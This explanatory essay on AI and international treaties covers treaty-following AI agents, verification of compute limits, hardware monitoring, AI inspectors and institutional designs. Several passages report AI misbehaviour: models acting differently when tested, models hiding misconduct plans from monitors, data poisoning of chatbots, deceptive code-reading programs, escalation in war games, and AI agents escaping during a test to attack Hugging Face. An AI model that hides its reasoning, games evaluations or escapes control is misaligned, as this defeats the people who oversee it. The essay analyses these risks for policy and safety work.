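If governments use AI agents for more of the work that breaking a treaty would require, such as running data centres or planning military operations, those agents could refuse to help. Whether a state kept its promise would then depend less on the goodwill of its future leaders. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that follow a state's instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty.

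They worry that agents without such limits would make treaties harder to trust. An official who orders a breach today needs people to carry it out, and those people may object, fear prosecution or talk to a journalist. A loyal AI agent might do none of these things. It might even break a treaty without an order, because it calculated that this would help its government. Foreign governments could not easily tell whether a breach had been ordered and might assume the worst, so a government acting in good faith would struggle to prove its innocence.

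### From order to refusal

States negotiate a treaty and promise to deploy only AI agents that follow it. The legal duties still belong to the states, and the text limits which goals and methods an agent may accept. The states also have to decide which agents the treaty covers. If it covers only the defence ministry's agents, a government could move forbidden work to another department.

Suppose a treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁷ computing operations. An official orders the AI agent managing a government data centre to start a run of 1.6 × 10²⁷. Before acting, the agent looks for treaty provisions that the order might breach and finds the limit. No plausible reading of the treaty allows the run, so the agent refuses and offers to start a smaller one.

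The official then asks for two runs of 0.8 × 10²⁷ each, with the second continuing where the first stopped. The agent has to work out whether the treaty would count them as one run. Under the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it should read the words in good faith, with their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and consider how the parties have applied the treaty so far. If the purpose stated in the preamble is to limit how capable any single model can become, the two runs look like one. If the agent puts the chance of a breach at 90%, and the treaty allows agents to accept a risk of at most 5%, the agent refuses again.

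The official could still give each half to a different agent. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that every agent in a team might conclude its own part was legal even when the whole was not. The official could also ask human engineers to do the job. Treaty-following agents block only some ways of cheating, so other countries would still need to monitor chips and data centres.

The two governments' agents might also follow the treaty sincerely and still disagree about what it means. Government lawyers often choose whichever defensible reading suits their side, and a government may want its agents to do the same. To prevent this, the parties could set up a tribunal whose rulings bind all the agents. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, including the split training run.

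A government might also try to corrupt the evidence that agents use. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A similar campaign could invent a history of how states had applied a treaty, so agents would need to rely on authenticated records.

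### Confidence in a rival's agents

These refusals do little to reassure a rival unless it can tell that the agents work this way. Inspectors could check that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, match those of an approved version. Each agent could also connect regularly to a certified server that compares its legal judgments with those of an independent agent. Or the parties could test the agents on many cases until they were satisfied with the answers, even without understanding how the agents reached them.

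Tests of an AI agent may be misleading, because a model can behave well when it expects to be graded and badly when it doesn't, as Højmark and colleagues' results suggest. The agent's written reasoning may also be an unreliable guide to how it makes decisions. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which models that were penalised for openly planning misconduct learned to hide their plans instead of abandoning them. In another experiment, models correctly described the method for identifying customary international law but had not used it to reach their answers.

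*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI system can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that today's agents are too unreliable for direct use and have more capable ones in mind. AI-written briefs have already earned average to superior scores in a leading international law competition for students, although the judges found their legal analysis weak.

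### Inspection, joint training and joint custody

More ambitiously, rival states could have their AI systems make and enforce agreements with each other. An AI system that controlled weapons and followed agreed rules indefinitely might be the enforcer that states lack in Fearon's theory. The American states did something similar when they gave a federal government control over military force, but rival great powers have never trusted any institution that much.

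AI systems might start by inspecting each other. Game theorists have studied this using programs that read each other's code before they act. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two players who both submit CliqueBot get 3 each. If one switches to a program that always defects, CliqueBot defects too, and the switcher gets 2. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even if they play only once. But *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection remains stable too.

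Real AI systems are much harder to read. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that researchers had mapped the connections between all of a tiny worm's neurons, of which there are only 302, but still could not explain most of what its nervous system does. An AI system could also set up a way to cheat somewhere else before letting a rival look inside it.

But inspection does not have to be perfect. In the bargaining example where war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, suppose they agree on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and suppose successful cheating would leave the victim with nothing. A should accept the deal if it thinks its chance of being successfully cheated is below about 17%, and B should accept if it thinks its own chance is below 25%.

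Rivals might more easily trust a new system that they trained together. Each could watch the data, code and training process, which would make it harder for the other to build in a secret loyalty. Leskelä describes a similar system, an arbitrator that several parties build together to check whether each of them intends to keep its promises. The arbitrator would probably have to be far more capable than the systems it judged, and the gains from agreement would have to cover its cost. The parties would also need to detect subtle sabotage, which might be as hard as reading each other's systems in the first place.

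Under joint custody, neither side could run or change a model without the other's consent. This arrangement would work only if neither side had a secret copy or could seize the hardware. Either side could also shut the model down by withholding consent, which would be a serious problem if both relied on it to control weapons.

Leskelä also discusses several mechanisms that do not require rivals to build anything together:

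| Mechanism | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems that cannot read each other rely on a third that both trust | Some systems that already understand each other, perhaps because they share components | Trust depends on accidents of design and history |
| A simple device responds automatically to set events | Triggers that match what the parties want | It cannot adapt to surprises |
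| A state bargains through an agent with different goals from its own | Proof of what the agent's goals are | The agent may be as hard to read as the state's other systems |
| Systems keep promises to protect their reputation | Future dealings worth more than one betrayal | It fails if one betrayal can eliminate the other side |

All these mechanisms could come too late. Rapid AI progress gives states more reason to negotiate, but one state might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone builds a system that both sides trust.

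### Experiments with promises and readable strategies

Language models often break promises that nobody enforces. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model cross a small board, paying for each square with a chip of the right colour. A player could promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves. Six models played on 80 boards, and on average they failed to keep 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Some players may have failed because they had run out of chips.

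When the players could also negotiate contracts that the game's software enforced, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which a separate model interpreted on every turn, worked less well. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with software contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. The players seem to have relied too heavily on these ordinary-language contracts and stopped making other trades they still needed.

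That result is a small reason for caution about treaty-following AI, which would also have to apply ordinary language. But software enforced the contracts in the experiment, and a player who could not pay what it owed scored zero. States have no such enforcer, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

Models are fairly good at predicting what simple strategies will do from their code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

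The researchers then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read an opponent's code. When they told it to deceive where useful, it sometimes wrote programs meant mainly to mislead, but these did not do much better than their opponents. In an evolutionary simulation of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable. Being able to read each other's code therefore made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. Inspecting a frontier AI system would also be far harder than reading a short program.

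Most of these devices and experiments involve two parties, and adding more could make peace harder to keep. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested four models in games based on theories of international relations and found that having several powers instead of two raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. The models may be reproducing what people have written about multipolar worlds, so this is weak evidence about real governments.

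### Why binding depends on control

A government can use an AI system to bind itself to a treaty only if its engineers can make the system follow instructions reliably. Without that ability, two governments could honestly work together to train a successor AI system and still end up with one that pursued goals neither of them wanted. Joint custody would let them decide together whether to run the system, but it would not let them control what the system did while running.

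*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armies relied on AI models that tend to escalate. It cites a 2024 experiment in which five models playing military or foreign policy decision-makers all escalated, sometimes suddenly. Those models are now old, but none of the newer ones in Payne's crisis games chose a concession.

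Even rare mistakes could add up. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect a single agent to make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. An agent that made 100,000 decisions a year and wrongly approved a breach in one of every 10,000 would break the treaty about ten times a year. Whether a rival tolerated this might depend on how serious the breaches were, since ten late reports are easier to forgive than ten cyberattacks.

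Treaty-following AI is least useful when governments have most reason to fear losing control of AI. They could still agree not to build the most dangerous systems, but people and simpler machines would have to enforce the agreement. As control improves, governments can use AI to make more detailed promises.

### Binding an AI and correcting it

A government's control over its AI agents also makes its commitments less credible, because a government that can train an agent to follow a treaty can usually train it to stop. Removing the government's ability to retrain the agent would reassure a rival, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct, as with the built-in refusals that Patell and Guest consider.

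One compromise would let either government stop its own agents at any time but require both to approve changes to the treaty rules. This works fairly well when a treaty forbids something, since a switched-off agent cannot start an illegal training run. It works less well when a treaty requires an agent to do something, such as share computing power, because a government could break its promise by switching the agent off. In either case, the government might replace the agent with one that ignores the treaty. Joint approval also makes some flaws in the rules hard to fix, because a government that benefits from a flaw can veto the change.

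The law of state responsibility gives governments another reason to keep an off-switch for their AI agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a state could be legally responsible for an agent partly because it can halt the agent's activities. Giving up that ability might make the state's promise firmer, but it might also weaken one of the grounds for holding the state responsible if the agent broke the promise.

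Commercial AI agents raise a similar problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mechanisms that make agents' promises enforceable, but also human approval before irreversible commitments and cancellation periods for valuable ones. A cancellation period gives people time to catch an error, but in a treaty it could also let a government back out after its rival had dismantled a weapon or shared a secret.

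Governments will also keep replacing their models. A treaty could require the agents that help build new models to make sure those models follow the treaty too. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that the agents might need so much access and authority that states would refuse to grant it, and that a misaligned agent with those powers would be dangerous.

### Threats, early commitments and bad terms

Technology that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Leskelä thinks promises will often be easier to prove, because checking another system's intentions takes effort and the target of a threat can refuse to cooperate. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they don't need the target's help. The Soviet Union, for example, is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear counterattack with very little human involvement. Such devices also carry the risk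 of accidents, as past near-launches caused by unusual weather showed.

Stronger commitments could also start a race to commit first. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) models two AI agents dividing a contested resource. Before they bargain, each can commit to limits on what it will accept, choose whether to learn the other's commitments, and prepare in other ways. Bargaining begins once each knows exactly which program the other will follow. If the programs lock in demands that total more than the resource, each agent turns to its fallback, which may be conflict.

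In the example where war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, suppose A commits first to accepting no less than 0.69. B then does better by taking the remaining 0.31 than by fighting. If B commits first to accepting no less than 0.49, A does better by taking 0.51. But if both make these commitments before hearing from the other, their demands add up to 1.18, more than the 1 available, and they fight. A state that expects the other to make such an extreme demand has little reason not to make one itself, since fighting would leave it only 0.01 worse off than giving in.

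Conditional commitments could prevent this. A's program might accept 0.6 if B's program accepts 0.4, and demand more only if B does. But A may need time to develop a program this sophisticated, and B could commit to a high demand in the meantime. DiGiovanni suggests that A might therefore refuse to learn about B's commitments, to show B that committing early would not influence A. If B did the same, both could lock in incompatible demands.

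DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. It also leaves out human developers, who might train their systems to bargain more cautiously. The model is most useful as a warning that two AI systems could still end up fighting even if they were very good at making credible commitments.

Even systems that both want cooperation can clash over how to enforce it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) compared nine written strategies for deciding whether to share a sum of money or keep it all. Each strategy could depend on the text of the other player's strategy. A language model judged all 81 pairings, and two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them. The strategy that shared only with players who would share back scored highest, and the one that always kept the money scored lowest.

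Two of the more successful strategies punished each other. One took money from players who were generous to cheats, while the other took money from anyone who would exploit a generous player. Rival AI systems might similarly agree to punish treaty violations but fight over how to treat a country that kept trading with the violator. The language models only judged the strategies, so the experiment does not show which ones AI systems would choose.

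Strong commitments could also make a bad agreement permanent. If AI systems were loyal to individual leaders instead of their countries, the leaders of the great powers could divide the world's resources among themselves and use those systems to keep everyone else out. Even a fair treaty could become harmful as circumstances changed. A tribunal could update how AI agents interpreted the treaty, although Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that states might withdraw if the rulings moved too far from what those states had agreed to.

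## What an agreement would have to verify

In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how this would work. A Chinese general cannot see whether an American officer weighed a computer's advice or just clicked "approve". A limit on the size of training runs is easier to check, because large runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that each can check.

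What rivals need to verify depends partly on whether anyone can control superintelligence. If nobody can, they mainly need to know whether anyone is building it. If its builder can, they also need to know whom it obeys and what it is doing. That is harder to check, because the same model on the same chips could be designing medicines one day and planning an attack the next.

### Limits on training

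Most detailed proposals limit the computing power used in training, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this proposal with three others, one of which sets the limit at 10²⁵ operations and two at 10²⁷.

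These limits are very different in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in eight years. A lower limit therefore requires inspectors to watch much smaller facilities.

Under such an agreement, each country would declare its data centres and what they had computed. Inspectors would check that the declared work happened, for instance by rerunning small parts of it and comparing the results. They would also check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. If a data centre used enough power for 30 days of training but its records covered only 20, the owner would have to explain the other 10.

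These checks could expose the model's weights, training data and code, which a rival would want to steal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to avoid this. The owner first hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. Later, the owner sends the file to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the file matches the string, run the agreed checks and release only the result. The paper lists a roadmap for such a data centre among the work still to be done.

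A country could also obey a limit on computing power and still build dangerous AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) would prefer to restrict dangerous AI directly, perhaps by having countries approve a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but they use computing limits as a stand-in because the science of AI safety is too immature. Better algorithms, however, can produce more capable AI with the same computing power. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. An agreement might therefore have to restrict research as well, and no known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

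### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Researchers are designing hardware that produces its own evidence, so that inspectors don't have to rely on the owner's records. A secure component on or beside the AI chip records what the chip does and digitally signs the record, so that nobody, including the owner, can alter it unnoticed. Some designs could also block forbidden work.

Some leading AI chips already have useful security features, including one that lets two parties run a computation on private data and see only the result. New features would take several years to spread, because old chips would remain in use. A rival would also struggle to confirm that a new chip had no secret functions, since nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

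Separate devices that monitor the traffic between chips could arrive sooner. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install them after as little as several months of focused effort. The devices can be simple enough to make in older factories, where both sides could watch them being made. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that a determined state could get around both kinds of hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

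Harack and colleagues also estimated how well countries could verify several types of agreement, both in July 2025 and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
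| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Progress since then has been real but small. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, but it does not cover undeclared chips. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes its own pilot on a single rack of chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in this technology, and its pilot was far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools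 for slowing AI development if necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

### Safety tests before release

Governments might instead promise that developers will test each powerful model before releasing it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the developer ran the tests properly and that the model released to the public is the one that passed. Cryptographic commitments could help with the second task. A commitment is a short string computed from the tested model, and a changed model would produce a different string.

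The developer does not want to hand over its model, and the inspecting government wants to hide some of its test questions so that nobody can train the model on the answers. A neutral data centre could protect both the model and the questions. The developer would still have to trust that the secret test measured safety and was not a way to extract information. Harack and colleagues therefore want more work on "meta-evaluations", which check that a test does what its owner claims.

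Even honest testing can miss a danger, because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Baker and colleagues add that proving a model scored below a limit on a risk test does not prove that the limit was right. Testing before release can also come too late, as when the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped during a test.

### What a model can and cannot do

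A developer can fairly easily prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it to outside evaluators. To prove that a model lacks an ability, the developer has to show that nobody could bring it out with a better prompt, new tools or a little extra training. Scher concludes that evaluators cannot currently put an upper bound on what a model can do. A low score therefore cannot prove compliance, though test results can justify a closer look, and an unexplained jump in ability might reveal forbidden research.

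In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words.

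An inspector with access to the model and an agreed set of texts could recalculate its perplexity, which makes it attractive as a measure for a treaty. But perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to abilities such as designing a weapon. New tools could also make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

Inspectors could also check a model's training data. Scher suggests that an agreement might cap computer code at 5% of that data, to keep models from becoming good at AI research. Checking the data would give inspectors a second source of evidence, but they would need access to it, and developers guard it closely.

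### How people use a model and whom it obeys

To check that nobody uses a model for a forbidden purpose, someone has to look at the requests people make and what the model does in response. AI companies already run automated classifiers that flag some kinds of misuse. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to extend these to forbidden AI research, but much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifiers cover everything.

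These checks also expose the most sensitive secrets. A company's requests might reveal its next product, and an army's might reveal its war plans. Measurements of power and memory use are less intrusive and may help distinguish training from ordinary use, but they would do little to distinguish a medical question from a military one.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes other modest checks that governments could try first on exported chips. Officials could compare a buyer's declared use with its line of business, or audit how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer. They would have reason to question a furniture maker that rented 10,000 AI chips, for example. Officials could use these checks to catch a suspicious customer, but not to find out what an army does with its own chips.

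Harack and colleagues are least optimistic about verifying agreements on AI-enabled weapons, because the weapons move around and armies will not want them inspected. The Shenzhen promise is therefore close to the hardest kind to verify.

An agreement may also have to verify whose orders a model would follow in a crisis. A cryptographic commitment can show which model is running, but not whom it is loyal to. Test orders might not reveal a hidden loyalty, so inspectors would learn more by checking the whole training process against agreed code and data. Amodo lists this as a possible target for verification. A government that mainly fears domination by its rival would want this access, but the rival would have strong reasons to refuse it.

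### Secret projects

Most of the checks so far work only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible, leaving aside legal and political obstacles. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing limit falls.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Inspectors could also check that a chip is still where its owner says it is by timing its replies to a trusted server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal goes there and back in that time, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server.

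Older chips are the bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Using this data, Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. By the earlier arithmetic, a million H100s could exceed even the highest proposed limit in a month, though hiding them all in one place would be very hard.

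In one small study of satellite images, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly enough to power 10,000 H100s, but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if a state deliberately hid them. Ten thousand chips would take years to exceed a compute limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but only days to exceed one of 10²⁴, so the stricter limit is much harder to enforce, though it gives more protection against dangerous AI.

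People may be a better source of evidence. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective ways to find secret projects. An agreement could reward whistleblowers, as the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

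These methods will probably weaken as AI systems take over more of the research. A secret project today needs skilled researchers, any of whom might talk. Once AI can do their work, a project may need little more than chips and a few loyal staff. Reliable control over AI systems would weaken these methods further, since systems that always obeyed their owners would also keep their secrets.

### How much detection is enough

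Inspectors do not have to catch every violation to deter cheating. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to a state if nobody detects it, and costs the state 30 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is q, the state can expect to gain

10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q.

This is negative when q is above 25%, so a state that cares only about the expected result will comply.

Several weak verification methods might be enough when combined. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: security features in chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. If each layer independently had only a 5% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 26%. But a state that could deceive one layer might also be good at deceiving the others.

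A decisive strategic advantage changes this calculation because the violator may never incur the penalty of 30. Suppose that half of the violations inspectors detect are found only after the violator has become too powerful to punish. The violator keeps the 10 in those cases, so the overall chance of detection has to exceed 50% to deter cheating. If only a fifth were found in time, even certain detection would not be enough. The gain might also be far larger than 10. If dominance were worth 1,000, timely detection would have to be more than 97% likely.

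Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* studies the timing problem. In its main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1. A country caught in time ends up in an open race, so it gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%. At that detection rate, a reckless leader who cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Protecting against such a leader would therefore require much better monitoring than deterring a sensible one.

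Verification also gets harder during a pause if countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it cheated at the start, but less than six months if it cheated after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months. If the rivals are equal and simply pulling ahead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating, because the cheater is ahead at once. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these timings are not forecasts.

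One variation of Gan's model is relevant to the fear of losing control of AI. If an open race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay in the pause than start racing, so its threat to retaliate would not be believable and monitoring could not deter the rival. After about six months of safety research during the pause, racing would be safe enough for the threat to work. A shared fear of AI can therefore help countries reach an agreement while making it harder to enforce. However, Gan's model allows retaliation only by racing, and real governments could also use sanctions or sabotage.

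### AI systems as inspectors

No human team could read all the code and experiment records that a large AI company produces. Scher expects automated review to be among the best ways to monitor declared organisations. An AI inspector could read everything and report only that a certain program contained a forbidden training method, so human inspectors would see fewer of the company's secrets.

Faster analysis could also make agreements last longer. In Gan's example, a two-month delay between discovering a violation and responding to it shortens the agreement from about 19 months to 11. If AI inspectors could settle an ambiguous alarm in days, they might recover some of those lost months.

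But both governments would have to trust the inspector. Scher points out that it must be competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the inspection. Outsiders would also need proof that it had reviewed everything it was supposed to. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory might spy, and a Chinese one might be lenient. Each government could run its own inspector inside a neutral data centre that released only a verdict, but they would still need a way to settle disagreements.

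False alarms would add to the work. If an AI inspector reviewed a million changes to a company's code each year and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have to investigate about three false alarms a day. Each investigation might expose a secret or start a diplomatic dispute. Harack and colleagues therefore ask whether governments would accept a fully automated system or want people to judge unclear cases.

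If governments agreed to a pause because they could not control advanced AI, it would be odd to put advanced AI in charge of enforcing it. They could use an older model that they understood better, but it might miss violations that a newer one would catch. They would still want some checks that did not depend on AI, such as power meters and human inspectors on site. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten propose shutting down a facility completely, which inspectors could confirm without trusting any AI.

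## What international institutions could do under different assumptions about control

Someone has to decide what inspectors look for, who reads their reports and how to respond to violations. States often give these jobs to an international institution. The kind of institution they would want for AI depends heavily on whether anyone can control the systems involved, because an agency that stops everyone from building superintelligence needs different powers from one that builds it and shares it.

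### Six designs

The simplest design is an incident channel, which lets rivals warn or question each other when an AI system does something dangerous. A safety-knowledge body would collect and share research on making AI safe, perhaps in return for promises. An inspectorate would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A moratorium treaty would forbid AI development beyond a stated level.

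Under the other two designs, international institutions would build AI instead of restraining it. A joint laboratory would do the most advanced research for all its members, much as CERN does for European physics. A consortium would sell shares in a common system, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did from 1964. The table gives a typical version of each design.

| Design | Members | Powers | Voting | Benefits | Remedy for defection | What it assumes about control |
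|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The two rivals | Pass on warnings and questions | None | Fewer mistaken retaliations | Stop trusting the messages | Very little, though accidents must be believable |
| Safety-knowledge body | Any willing state | Collect and share research | Consensus on what to share | Findings go to members | Stop sharing | More knowledge can improve it |
| Inspectorate | States that accept inspection | Inspect sites and report | Majority of a board | Help with civilian AI | Suspend help, refer to the UN Security Council | Owners can make their systems comply |
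| Moratorium treaty | Every state able to build the forbidden AI | Ban and shut down development | Both leading states must agree to lift the ban | A shared danger recedes | Sanctions, loss of chip supplies | Nobody can yet control AI above the limit |
| Joint laboratory | The rivals and some partners | Do all the most advanced research | Both rivals approve major steps | Equal access to results | Exclusion | The laboratory can achieve it |
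| Consortium | States and firms that invest | Build a shared system and sell its use | By share, with a cap | By share or use | Suspend votes, then expel | Good enough to sell a reliable service |

Negotiators could combine these designs. For example, a moratorium would need inspectors, and a knowledge body could help decide when it was safe to lift it.

### The incident channel of September 2026

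The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House text announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI", and adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

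"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is Donald Trump's preferred name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. An executive order made the change official four days after the summit, according to *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The American government also said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text does not use it. This hardly matters for a telephone line, but it would matter a lot in a treaty that limited "SI", because one side might think the treaty covered only systems far beyond human ability and the other might think it covered all AI.

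As Berkowitz points out, neither government has explained which incidents the channel is for or what each must tell the other. A useful channel would at least name the offices at each end, define an incident and set a deadline for reporting one. Even then, a government can report only what it knows. A one-day deadline would not have produced a warning of July's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI noticed the attack too late.

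How well states control their AI also affects whether other states believe them when they say an attack was unintended. Suppose American AI agents disrupt a Chinese power grid, and Washington calls Beijing to say that nobody ordered it. If such systems are known to escape control sometimes, the explanation is plausible and may prevent retaliation, but Washington could also use it to excuse a deliberate attack. If control is known to be reliable, that excuse no longer works, but Beijing would also disbelieve Washington in the rare case when the agents really had escaped. Either way, Washington would need to offer evidence, such as the agents' logs or proof that it had shut them down.

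### The Shenzhen talks and the United Nations

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and the accounts of this meeting differ more. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, announced the agreement to keep people involved in military decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China instead said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

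The Chinese phrase is broader because it also covers a civilian system that escapes from a laboratory. Bessent's version is more specific, but it could permit a system that nobody fully controls as long as an officer approves each strike. The two governments could repeat their own versions for years without finding out whether they disagree.

The US and Chinese governments have done something similar before. After their leaders' May summit in Beijing, both claimed to have achieved "strategic stability". Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it. Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the relationship. Liu calls this a useful ambiguity. It probably helps two leaders finish a summit, but it would be much less useful to an inspector who had to decide whether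 someone had broken an agreement.

The two governments also disagree about who else should be involved. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

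The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups. Neither can inspect data centres or impose penalties, and both deal only with non-military AI. They most resemble the safety-knowledge body in the table, except that they share information without conditions.

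### Trading knowledge for restraint

A country that is ahead in AI might instead share some of its knowledge on condition that its rival stays out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, model such a bargain. Two countries build up basic AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Any new discovery at the frontier might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one it will be. In each period:

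- Each country decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and produces a discovery with probability ν.
- Any country doing research causes an accident with probability φ, and each accident costs both countries λ.
- A new discovery at the frontier is transformative AI with probability θ. From then on, the winner gains τ per period and the loser loses κ.
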